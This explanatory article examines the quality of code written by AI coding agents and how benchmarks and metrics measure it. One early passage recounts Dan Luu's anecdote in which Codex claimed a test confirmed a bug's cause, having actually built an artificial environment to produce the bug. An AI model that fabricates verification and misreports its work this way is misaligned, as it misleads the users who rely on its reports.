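# The quality of code written by AI coding agents, and whether training rewards capture it

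## Coding agents, the complaint about their code, and how code quality is measured

A coding agent is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works directly on a software project. It reads the project's repository (the source files and their change history), edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Coding agents now write large amounts of working software, but many experienced programmers who use them daily say the code is bloated, repetitive and hard to change.

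Code quality is whatever makes one working program better than another, especially how easily people can understand, correct and extend it. Programmers have tried to measure it since the 1970s. Coding agents have made the problem more pressing because AI companies train them largely by rewarding code that passes tests, and a program can pass every test and still be hard to understand or change.

### From a task description to a pull request

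A run begins with a task in ordinary language, often an issue, which is a bug report or request filed against the project. A program around the model, called the harness, puts the task in the model's context (the text it can read at one time) along with a list of tools for searching the repository, opening a file, replacing lines and running a command. The model writes a call to one of these tools, and the harness executes it and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the result and writes its next call, and this cycle sometimes repeats hundreds of times.

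To fix a typical bug, the agent searches for the function named in the issue, opens the file, writes a short script that reproduces the failure, edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message with no tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. The patch is the difference between the old and new files. In everyday use, agents then open a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes, "under their own name", according to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of five agents in public projects. A maintainer, someone responsible for the repository, accepts (merges) the PR or sends it back.

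An agent's claim that it succeeded is weak evidence that it did. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, the programmer Dan Luu recalls asking Codex, running a 2025 GPT model, to find the change that had introduced a bug. The agent named one and reported that a test confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which was convincing, but when he tried the steps by hand, he found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment in which the bug would appear.

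Benchmarks rely on tests that the agent did not write. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, takes real issues from open-source Python projects, each with the fix that a human programmer made. The agent receives the repository as it stood before the fix. When the agent finishes, the benchmark runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests check that the bug is gone or the feature exists. They fail on the old code and must pass after the change. Pass-to-pass tests check that nothing else broke. They pass on the old code and must still pass. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and an agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves. The length and design of the patch do not affect this rate.

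### The complaint

Andrej Karpathy is not opposed to AI coding tools, but he has memorably made the complaint about their code three times, each at a different stage of the technology. He co-founded OpenAI, led AI at Tesla, and in 2025 coined the term "vibe coding" for letting a model write the code while hardly looking at it.

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy had just released nanochat, a repository of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a small ChatGPT clone. He had tried Claude Code and Codex on it and called them "net unhelpful", a remark that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted in a blog note titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy explained why in an interview of the same title with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had written his own routine for synchronizing eight graphics processors, and the models kept pushing him towards the standard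 component. He said they were "way too over-defensive" and wrapped his code in try-catch statements, which intercept an error so that the program can carry on. He also said they used outdated interfaces and added complexity everywhere.

Part of the complaint is that the code doesn't suit the project. Code that catches every error may be prudent in a payment system, but it clutters a teaching repository whose author wants the program to stop when an assumption fails.

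Andrej Karpathy went from writing about 80 percent of his code by hand in November 2025 to leaving about 80 percent to agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. A later report, The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, links the change to the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2. His most quoted criticism of agents comes from the January 2026 post that announced the switch, which is quoted at length in a Hacker News thread opened by the user bigwheels (2026). Karpathy wrote that agents bloat abstractions and leave dead code behind. They will build something inefficient and brittle in 1,000 lines, and when he asks whether they couldn't just do it another way, they agree at once and cut it to 100. A few instructions in the file that Claude Code reads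 at the start of each session had not fixed these problems. He still called the change overall a "net huge improvement".

The third occasion was a talk at AI Ascent, a Sequoia Capital event held in San Francisco on 20 April 2026, according to the host's page, *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). Two transcripts, *Andrej Karpathy* (2026) and *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026), agree closely on the passage about code. Karpathy said that looking at what agents write sometimes gives him "a little bit of a heart attack". He listed bloat, a lot of copy-paste, and awkward, brittle abstractions, and concluded, "It works, but it's just really gross." He also described trying to get models to simplify microGPT, a project to reduce the training of a language model to the simplest possible program. He kept prompting them to simplify it further, but they couldn't.

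The microGPT story seems to conflict with the one from January, when the model cut its code by 90% on request. The difference is probably that in January Karpathy saw the simpler design himself and pointed it out to the model, whereas on microGPT he asked the model to find it.

Karpathy made his April remarks about gross code and microGPT when an interviewer asked whether taste and judgement might matter less over time. He said he hoped the models would improve, and guessed that they had not because taste is "not part of the RL" (reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts). There is "probably no aesthetics cost or reward", he said, "or it's not good enough". He saw no fundamental obstacle, and said the laboratories "haven't done it yet, almost".

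Retellings tend to drop those hedges. Philipp Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* follows the quotation with "They just haven't yet", which is Dubach's own sentence and is less hedged than Karpathy's. Even the version Karpathy posted himself, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), omits the "almost"; he said he had a language model clean up the transcript. Karpathy was running his own company at the time and joined Anthropic only some weeks later, as The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly mistakes"* reports. His remark about rewards is therefore an informed outsider's inference from the code he saw, and it leaves open the possibility that laboratories already have such a reward but that it works badly.

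Between October and April, Karpathy reversed his view of whether agents are useful but barely changed his view of their code. His criticism carries some weight, since someone who has just been won over has little reason to exaggerate the flaws. But he is one programmer describing mostly his own small projects, with models no newer than Claude Opus 4.7. George Hotz, who spent six months trying agents on his machine-learning library tinygrad, was harsher. He found that they produce prototypes quickly but handle details poorly, and that their flaws get harder to detect as models improve. Other people report the opposite. A commenter in the thread that bigwheels opened finds his code better than before, because the agent does the tidying he could never be bothered to do.

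*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) compared patches from models on the main SWE-bench leaderboard with the human fix for the same issue, leaving out changes to test files. It counted a patch as bloated if it was more than one and a half times the size of the human fix. For every model, more than 15 percent of the patches for tasks it resolved were bloated, and the share tended to be higher for newer models. The threshold is low for small fixes, since a seven-line patch counts as bloated if the human fix was four lines, and a longer patch can be the better one. Still, the trend suggests that stronger models don't automatically write leaner code.

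### One function, written twice

An invented example makes the faults concrete. An online shop charges a flat delivery fee for each country. Its repository holds a table of fees, `RATES = {"DE": 5, "FR": 7}`, and a helper, `check_weight`, that raises an error if a parcel's weight is zero or less. An issue asks for a surcharge of two euros for every kilogram above the first. Someone who knows the repository might leave the function like this:

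```python
def shipping_fee(weight_kg, country):
    check_weight(weight_kg)
    fee = RATES[country]
    if weight_kg > 1:
        fee += 2 * (weight_kg - 1)
    return fee
```

And here is the same feature in the style that Karpathy complains of:

```python
class ShippingFeeCalculator:
    def __init__(self, rates=RATES):
        self.rates = rates

    def _validate_weight(self, weight_kg):
        if weight_kg <= 0:
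            raise ValueError("weight must be positive")

    def calculate(self, weight_kg, country):
        self._validate_weight(weight_kg)
        try:
            fee = self.rates[country]
        except KeyError:
            fee = 5
        if weight_kg > 1:
            fee += 2 * (weight_kg - 1)
        return fee

def shipping_fee(weight_kg, country):
    return ShippingFeeCalculator().calculate(weight_kg, country)
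```

Suppose the fail-to-pass test checks that sending a 3 kg parcel to Germany costs 9 euros, and the pass-to-pass tests check that a 1 kg parcel still costs 5 euros and that the shop refuses a weight of zero. Both versions pass all these tests.

The class is clearly bloat, because the function alone could do everything it does. It is also a poor abstraction. A class is useful when it bundles data with the operations on that data, or when several callers need variants of it, but here the only caller creates one instance, uses it once and discards it. The `_validate_weight` function duplicates `check_weight`, a helper that the repository already had. If the shop later adds an upper limit of 30 kg to `check_weight`, the new code will still accept heavier items.

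The worst line is `fee = 5`. When a country is missing from the table, the short version stops with an error and somebody fixes the table. The long version charges a parcel to Japan at the German rate without reporting an error. Programmers call this a silent fallback, and it makes the code brittle because the code works only until someone sends a parcel to a new country. The line also duplicates the German fee, so the copy will stay at 5 when the real fee changes.

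### What the standard metrics count

The oldest metrics require only the source text. Logical lines of code are statements, so blank lines, comments and line breaks don't change the count. The short version has 6 logical lines. The long version has 17, counting `except` as a separate statement: 3 for the class header and constructor, 3 for the validator, 9 for `calculate` and 2 for the outer function.

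Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a function. It equals edges minus nodes plus two in a graph where the nodes are blocks of code and the edges are possible jumps between them. For ordinary code, one can instead count the points where execution can branch and add one. The short version branches once, at `if`, so its complexity is 2. In the long version, the constructor has a complexity of 1 because it has no branches; the validator has 2, with one branch; `calculate` has 3, with branches at `except` and `if`; and the outer function has 1, with no branches.

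| | Short version | Agent-style version |
|---|---|---|
| Logical lines | 6 | 17 |
| Functions | 1 | 4 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, sum | 2 | 7 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, highest in one function | 2 | 3 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, mean per function | 2 | 1.75 |

In the last row, the worse code has a better average complexity per function, because its needless functions are trivial and lower the mean. McCabe suggested a limit of 10 for a single function, and both versions would pass a tool that enforces it. A report of "average complexity" for agent-written code is hard to interpret without knowing what the average is taken over.

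Cognitive complexity, a later measure from the company SonarSource, is meant to measure how hard code is for a person to follow. It adds 1 for each break in the straight flow of reading, plus 1 for each level of nesting around that break. Three `if` statements in a row score 3, while an `if` inside an `if` inside an `if` scores 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. In the shipping example, the short version has a cognitive complexity of 1 and the long version 3, since neither has any nesting.

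Halstead volume is calculated from a program's symbols, meaning its operators and operands. A program with *N* symbols, of which *n* are distinct, has a volume of *N* × log₂ *n*. The statement `fee = fee + 2` has five symbols (`=`, `+`, `fee` twice, `2`) and four distinct ones, so its volume is 5 × 2 = 10. Volume grows with the total number of symbols and the number of distinct symbols, whether or not they do anything useful.

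Duplication is the share of code that occurs more than once. A detector looks for matching runs of symbols and ignores those below a minimum length, often several lines, to avoid flagging trivial resemblances. The copied weight check would be too short to detect. If an agent rewrites the same logic with different names and in a different order, many detectors miss it, however long it is.

Churn is the amount of code that people add, change or delete over a period, and measuring it requires the project's history. High churn soon after a merge can mean that colleagues had to repair the change, so *Not All Agents Are Equal* tracks it alongside reverts, the merges that a project later undoes. High churn can equally mean that the feature was popular and grew. The benchmark SlopCodeBench adds two measures, verbosity and structural erosion, for code that gets worse as an agent keeps extending it.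 *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, also tabulates these two measures.

### Correctness, maintainability and taste

Code is correct if it does what it should. Tests establish this only for the cases they contain. Maintainability is how easily someone can understand, correct and extend the code later. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) describes it as how well code "can be modified and extended over time". Low maintainability creates technical debt, a metaphor that the programmer Ward Cunningham coined in 1992. A shortcut taken now makes later changes take more work, and the extra work is the interest on the debt. The second weight check is a small debt of this kind, because it will add work when the rule changes.

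Hard-to-maintain code now burdens agents as well as human developers. *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) examined whether Qwen3-Coder-30B writes better tests for well-maintained code, and reports an initial link between a file's maintainability and the number of tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) that the model uses on it. The evidence is limited because it is a correlation from one mid-sized model. If the link holds, agents that write tangled code also make their own next task more expensive.

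Taste is the judgement needed to pick the simplest and most fitting design among several that work. It is harder to define than maintainability because good advice conflicts. Willison (2026), in *Writing code is cheap now*, says that good code works and that its author has confirmed this. It also solves the right problem, handles errors predictably, does only what is needed, and comes with tests and current documentation. Its design should leave room for future changes, but he warns that complexity added for changes that may never come is often bad code.

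Which of those two pieces of advice applies to the shipping class depends on the shop's plans, which can't be determined from the code alone. The class's `rates` parameter would let the shop charge business customers from a different table. If the shop plans to do that next month, the class looks like sensible planning, but if it never does, everyone who reads the code has to understand an option with no use.

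In practice, much of the code that experienced programmers dismiss as ugly will also be incorrect under conditions nobody has tried yet. In April, Karpathy told his audience about MenuGen, a small app of his in which users sign in with a Google account and buy credits through the payment service Stripe. His agent matched purchases to users by email address. This works when the two addresses are the same, as they probably are in any test a hurried developer writes, but anyone who uses a different address for payments loses their money. Karpathy considers this a failure of judgement, since a persistent user ID was the obvious design, but it is also a bug.

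### Three instruments for judging code

To judge quality beyond the tests, evaluators can use static metrics, which a program computes from the source code without running it. They can also ask a language model to score the patch against a rubric (a written list of criteria), or have a person read the patch.

| | Cost of judging one change | What it tends to miss | Dependence on the project's conventions |
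|---|---|---|---|
| Static metrics | Seconds of computing | Whether the code is needed at all; whether a fallback is safe; copies under other names | Almost none, unless the team writes its own rules |
| Model with a rubric | One or more model calls | Whatever lies outside the files and criteria it receives; scores can shift between runs | As much as the rubric and the supplied files spell out |
| Human review | Minutes to hours of someone who knows the code | Faults buried in long patches; reviewers also disagree | Heavy, including conventions that nobody has written down |

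The advantages of static metrics are scale and consistency. One early study in the tables of *Beyond Passing Tests* found maintainability issues in 1,930 of 4,066 programs from ChatGPT, far more programs than a team would read closely. But static metrics measure local properties. The health score in *Code Health in LLM-Based Test Generation* covers properties such as nesting and complexity, which exist in any code regardless of its purpose. Most of the faults in the shipping example are of a different kind. For instance, `_validate_weight` is redundant because `check_weight` already does the same thing, which a reader can't tell without knowing about both functions. There is also some direct evidence that static metrics miss important differences. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* examined cases in which a later change succeeded on human code and failed on agent code, or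 the reverse, and found that traditional static metrics generally did not explain the difference.

A model acting as judge can in principle catch all of this if it can read the rest of the repository. If it is given only the patch, it has no information about `check_weight`. Under a rubric that asks for "robust error handling", it might even award points for the silent fallback. Karpathy is hopeful about this approach. Asked in April what would remain hard to automate, he said that almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, and that even for writing one could imagine a council of model judges. Whether such a council's verdicts would reflect taste or only a checklist written by people with taste depends on the rubric and the model, and the only way to find out is to compare them with the verdicts of people who know the project.

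Of the three measures, human review comes closest to capturing what people complain about. A maintainer of nanochat would have rejected the try-catch statements at a glance, while a generic rubric might have scored them highly. Human review is also the scarcest of the three, and agents add to reviewers' workload by sending more patches and longer ones. A second commenter in bigwheels's thread describes colleagues who paste a requirement into an agent and ship whatever passes the existing tests, without much understanding of the code. Hotz thinks large organisations are most at risk because their weaker developers cannot spot the flaws.

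Luu doubts that review deserves its reputation. He has seen a workflow with heavy automated testing and no human review, and says it gave much higher quality than any workflow he knows that relies on review. His essay is mostly about bugs, and he may well be right about those. Automated tests that run a program on millions of odd inputs will find the bug with the parcel to Japan sooner than a tired reviewer will, but they will never reveal a problem with the class.

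## Judging one finished change: tests against maintainers' review

Test results and maintainers' judgments often differ on the same patch. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, quantified the difference in March 2026. It asked maintainers of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench issues whose tests people have checked by hand, whether they would merge patches that coding agents had written for those issues. METR had made a smaller comparison in August 2025, on 18 harder tasks with one model and its own staff as reviewers.

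### METR's review

Four maintainers took part: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They judged 296 PRs from agents running five models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The issues were small, and the human fixes for them changed about 17 lines on average. The maintainers also judged 47 of those human fixes, which their projects had merged at the time. METR did not tell them who wrote each patch, but they may have remembered an old fix or recognised an agent's style.

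The reviewers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason when they requested changes. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. A side check suggests that this rule rarely rejected good patches. Maintainers looked at failing patches for 27 issues and found an acceptable patch for only one of those issues. Other conditions favoured the agents, since METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the reviewers to overlook missing tests.

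The reviewers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches, even though the projects had once merged all of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted scores 50 percent. Test pass rates don't change, because every human patch passes the tests. If the same model passes the tests on 60 percent of the issues, the adjustment shrinks the gap between tests and maintainers from 26 points to 10.

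The correction assumes that reviewers are as inconsistent in judging agents' patches as they are in judging human ones. It also relies on a sample of only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent, so a raw score of 34 percent could become a corrected score of anywhere from 42 to 62 percent. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

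After the correction, the models scored on average 24.2 points higher with the tests than with the maintainers. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. METR repeated the calculation on several subsets of the data:

| Data | Tests minus maintainers, in points (standard error) | Difference in yearly progress, in points per year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All, corrected | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
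| All, raw | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that were the best at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gaps in the middle column are well supported, since each is several times its standard error. The right-hand column addresses whether the gap is growing. Across all the data, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance, but that difference is less than twice its standard error. It almost disappears when only the best models are counted, and in scikit-learn it reverses. The raw figure looks more certain, but scores will rise more slowly on a scale where human patches reach only 68 than on one where they reach 100. METR calls the evidence on the trend weak.

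### What the maintainers objected to

METR sorted the refusals by their main reason: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the issue. The last two are bugs that the tests missed, so the 24 points don't measure code quality alone.

The reasons patches fell short changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. They accepted only slightly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it mostly turned patches that would have failed the tests into patches that failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, so models with similar test scores can write code of quite different quality.

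The agents also had only one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can make the changes a reviewer requests and resubmit. Many of the quality complaints look fixable in a second round. METR acknowledges this and does not claim that the models are unable to satisfy a maintainer. It expects better prompting to remove many of the faults. Its result shows that a benchmark score overstates how many first drafts by models from 2024 and 2025 are ready to merge.

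METR also expressed the gap in terms of task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests, but about 8 minutes if it means satisfying maintainers. These estimates are imprecise because the issues in SWE-bench Verified vary too little in how long they take to fix, but the difference is large.

### Design rules that the tests do not contain

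To separate design from bugs, someone has to write down what good design means in a particular project. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract design constraints from old code review comments in six projects. Each constraint consists of a problem, the accepted ways of solving it, and the conditions under which each solution applies. Human annotators then checked which constraints were relevant to which issues. The result, SWE-Shield, links 495 issues from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro to 1,787 constraints.

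One constraint concerns a file-locking function in the web framework Django. The function should catch only the error raised when the lock is already taken. The agents' patch caught every operating-system error, which can hide unrelated failures. Karpathy complained about this over-defensive style, and in this case a reviewer's written objection provides a standard for judging it.

Another case shows how closely design and correctness are related. A Django query returned duplicate rows, and a developer fixed this by adding `distinct()`. The project merged the patch after it passed the tests, but reverted it when it caused problems on PostgreSQL. The issue stayed open for almost ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose one other than `distinct()`. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, the agent added `distinct()`, and its patch passed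 every SWE-bench test for the issue.

Three language models vote on whether a patch satisfies a constraint, violates it, or is not subject to it. A patch counts as satisfactory only if at least one constraint applies and it satisfies all that do. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 73.8 percent of the issues from SWE-bench Verified. Its patches were satisfactory on 39.2 percent of the issues and violated a constraint on 36.7 percent. No constraint applied on the remaining 24.2 percent.

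Yu and colleagues conclude that fewer than half of the resolved issues fully satisfy the constraints. The share is 41 percent for this agent, but their own figures show Claude Sonnet 4.5 reaching 53 percent in another harness on the issues from SWE-bench Pro. The other patches include some to which no constraint applied. The published breakdown of passing patches must count these with the violators, because its four groups add up to 100 percent and none is neutral. The totals imply that between 27 and 50 percent of the first agent's passing patches broke a constraint.

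Passing the tests was almost unrelated to compliance. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was at most 0.12 for the seven combinations of agent and model, and none of the associations was statistically significant. The voting models agreed with human experts on 81 percent of the sampled patches, so errors in their verdicts may have hidden part of a real link, but a strong link would probably still have been visible.

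Yu and colleagues noticed that some of the human fixes also break relevant constraints, but they do not report how many, so there is no human baseline like METR's 68 percent to compare with the agents' violation rates.

They also gave agents the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their patches. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of issues with violations fell from 37.2 to 30.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9 to 35.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This improvement is smaller than METR's optimism about prompting would suggest, even though the agents had the same rules the judges used to score them. For every model except GPT-5, the revision also broke some patches that had passed the tests. Not knowing the project's rules explains some of the violations, but these models also had trouble applying rules they had been given.

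### Carrying out a redesign and choosing one

Following a design rule is easier than seeing what a codebase needs. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested the two abilities separately, using 100 large refactorings (changes to code's structure that preserve its behaviour) that developers had made in 87 open-source repositories. On average, each touched 92 files and about 2,600 lines.

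In the instructed track, the agent receives a description of the refactoring that averages 1,900 characters. In the open track, it receives only a pointer to the area that needs work, which averages 38 characters.

Scoring relies on static rules that describe patterns the developer removed or introduced. In one project, the developer replaced a general function for reading stored data with a separate function for each kind of data. One rule matches calls to the old function. Another matches calls to any function whose name and form fit the new scheme, so the agent does not have to guess the developer's exact names. The alignment score is the share of rules that the agent's version satisfies, or zero if the agent breaks the project's tests.

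With detailed instructions, GPT-5.2 scored 69.6 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 32.1 percent, and the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 10.7 percent. Much of the difference came from broken tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67 percent of the rules, but it often ran search-and-replace commands across the whole repository, and its patches kept the tests working on only 43 of the 100 tasks. GPT-5.2 edited each place individually, and its patches kept the tests working on 76 tasks.

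Given only the area, GPT-5.2 fell to 7.9 percent, still the best result of any model. It reached 15.1 percent when it had to write a plan first, and 20.6 percent when it wrote several plans and a judge who knew what the developer had done picked the closest. This suggests that GPT-5.2 sometimes proposed the developer's idea but would not have chosen it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from the extra plans.

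The fall from 70 to 8 percent overstates the agents' lack of taste, because a 38-character hint leaves room for many sensible refactorings and the score counts only the one that a particular developer chose. No human programmer has attempted the open track, so nobody knows what a good score would be, and an expert new to the project might also do poorly.

The patches themselves are more informative. Thillen and colleagues read a sample from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that some agents fixed a typo in a class name but ignored the rest of that area of the code. Others avoided updating hundreds of import statements by adding a compatibility layer, which left the old structure in place under a new one. No reasonable developer would defend these choices as a matter of taste. Karpathy ran into the same weakness with microGPT.

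### Do stronger models write more bloated code?

*AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, May 2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between the volume of code and the number of architectural defects. That figure has nothing to do with the strength of models, but in July 2026 the blog post *Stronger Models, More Bloated Code* used it to support the widely repeated claim that stronger models write more bloated code.

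Zhu and colleagues studied 20 small applications, such as a Pac-Man game and an online bookstore. MetaGPT, a system in which several agents play the roles in a software company, built all of them with one model, Qwen-Coder 480B. A static analysis tool then counted "smells", patterns that usually indicate poor design. Zhu and colleagues ranked the applications by length and by number of architectural smells, and the two rankings were nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

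The correlation between program length and code smells uses raw counts, so it can't show that quality falls as programs grow. If a model produced exactly one smell for every 500 lines, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the code would be equally good at every size. Showing a decline would require measuring smells per line. The paper also reports that more detailed requirements did not reduce the smells. But the later prompts mostly added features, such as coins and a menu in a road-crossing game, so they tested the effect of a bigger job more than that of a better description of the same job.

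The claim about stronger models comes from a separate test, in which five models each solved 90 programming-contest problems without running any code. The tool counted functions that were too long:

| Author of the solutions | Long functions, short prompt | Long functions, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 7 | 7 |
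| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 11 | 13 |
| Human programmers | 1 | 1 |

The larger Qwen model wrote more long functions than the smaller one, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, the proprietary flagship, wrote fewer than the small Qwen model on the short prompt. The counts are small, and five models are too few to establish a general rule. Zhu and colleagues also found that on problems too hard for any model, the weaker ones stopped after a few lines while the stronger ones wrote long attempts, and a short wrong answer counts as cleaner than a long one. In the comparison of SWE-bench patches with human fixes, newer models tended to have more bloated patches. This is better evidence for the suspicion that stronger models write more bloated code, because the comparison included only patches that worked.

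### Newer models and criteria written by maintainers

For models released since mid-2026, the closest thing to METR's exercise is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down in advance what they would require of a PR. Tests check behaviour, scripts check whether the patch strays outside its task, and a language model judges readability and fit with the project. No maintainer reads the agents' patches. The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the problem.

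Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a PR that failed them. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero, and any other patch is scored by the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. In one C++ task, the agent must create a function `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in the project. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the standard error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but if the project later changes the function to write to a file, only the first line will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. The maintainer had made this requirement a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

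In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. By October Cognition had revised the benchmark and then replaced it with a harder one. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for six models on both:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
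| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

A patch can clear every blocker and still lose points for style, so the share of patches without a blocking fault is at least the 45.5 percent score and perhaps a good deal higher. The score is therefore not the share that maintainers would merge. Scores dropped between versions because the criteria became stricter and the tasks became larger, with 89 percent more changed lines in the reference solutions, but these figures cannot separate the two effects.

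The benchmark deserves some caution. Cognition has a commercial interest in it and keeps the tasks private, so outsiders cannot check the criteria. Lu and colleagues claim an 81 percent improvement over SWE-bench Pro, but describe it in one place as fewer wrong patches accepted and in another as fewer errors of both kinds. The research group Epoch AI includes the earlier version in its benchmark collection, where the entry, *FrontierCode 1.1*, is labeled "Not enough info".

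Even so, FrontierCode bears on METR's hope that better prompting would fix much of the problem. The June version gave agents the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style with each task, much as a team would for its own agents. Claude Opus 4.8 had such guidelines for the `LOG_WARNING()` task, but they did not mention warnings that run over several lines. The maintainer expected anyone who understood the function's purpose to account for them.

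## Judging code that an agent extends again and again

A maintainer who refuses the half-finished `LOG_WARNING()` patch is predicting that someone will change the function later and miss some of the warnings. A benchmark of single tasks ends before that change, so it can't test the prediction.

A benchmark can include later changes by giving the agent new requirements for a program it has already written. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20 problems split into 93 checkpoints. A later version, available by May 2026, has 36 problems and 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and the files it left behind, but not the earlier conversation.

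The specifications describe only what a user of the program can see, such as command-line arguments or the replies of a web service. They name no internal functions, classes or modules, because that would make some of the design decisions the benchmark is meant to evaluate. The agent never sees the tests, since a test that calls a function named `parse_rule` would reveal part of a design. At each new checkpoint, the agent extends its own earlier code and has to deal with the consequences of its choices, whereas some earlier benchmarks swap in a correct solution between checkpoints.

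### A search tool in five checkpoints

One of the problems asks for a program that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the program must find exact strings and regular expressions (text patterns) in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds patterns with placeholders, so that `$X == $X` finds any comparison of an expression with itself. The fourth adds another kind of rule and automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

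The quickest solution to the first checkpoint loops over files ending in `.py`, runs a text search on each, and passes every test. At the second checkpoint, the agent has to pull the file handling out of the main function before it can add a language, which is a minor nuisance. The early choice causes more trouble at the third checkpoint, because a text search can find `total == total` but can't reliably match longer expressions with nested brackets and line breaks. The program now has to parse each file into a tree that represents the code's structure, with a different grammar for each language. An agent that kept a table of languages from the start can add a parser to each entry, but one that built everything around text has to rewrite the core or add a second search engine to the first.

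Orlanski and colleagues describe results for seven agents. All seven passed every test at the first two checkpoints, although some had built extensible designs and others had hard-coded the two original kinds of rule. At the third checkpoint, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 40 of 44 tests, while GPT 5.2 Codex and GPT 5.3 Spark passed about half and failed all six tests of the core feature. By the fifth checkpoint, their failures had grown from 21 to 40.

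The example is persuasive about how a design can block a requirement, but less so about how often this happened. Matching patterns on syntax trees is hard in itself, so the two agents that collapsed might have failed even with a good design.

### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues track two properties of the code at every checkpoint. Structural erosion is the degree to which complexity sits in functions that are already too complex. Each function gets a mass, which depends mostly on its cyclomatic complexity and less on its length:

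mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(source lines)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose the online shop from the delivery-fee example has an 80-line program with three functions of 25 lines each and 5 lines of imports. The program now has to accept orders from a courier's files, which takes six new branches. The agent can add the branches to `import_orders`, the function that reads orders, or write a new function for them.

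| Function | Mass before | Mass after, branches added to `import_orders` | Mass after, new function |
|---|---|---|---|
| `import_orders` | 12 × √25 = 60 | 18 × √49 = 126 | 60 |
| `price_order` | 6 × √25 = 30 | 30 | 30 |
| `print_label` | 2 × √25 = 10 | 10 | 10 |
| `read_courier_file` | none | none | 7 × √25 = 35 |
| **Erosion** | 60 ÷ 100 = 0.60 | 126 ÷ 166 = 0.76 | 60 ÷ 135 = 0.44 |

Adding a feature can therefore lower erosion. But the cutoff at 10 is crude, because splitting `import_orders` into two functions with complexities of 6 and 7 would bring the original program's erosion to zero, even if the functions made no sense on their own.

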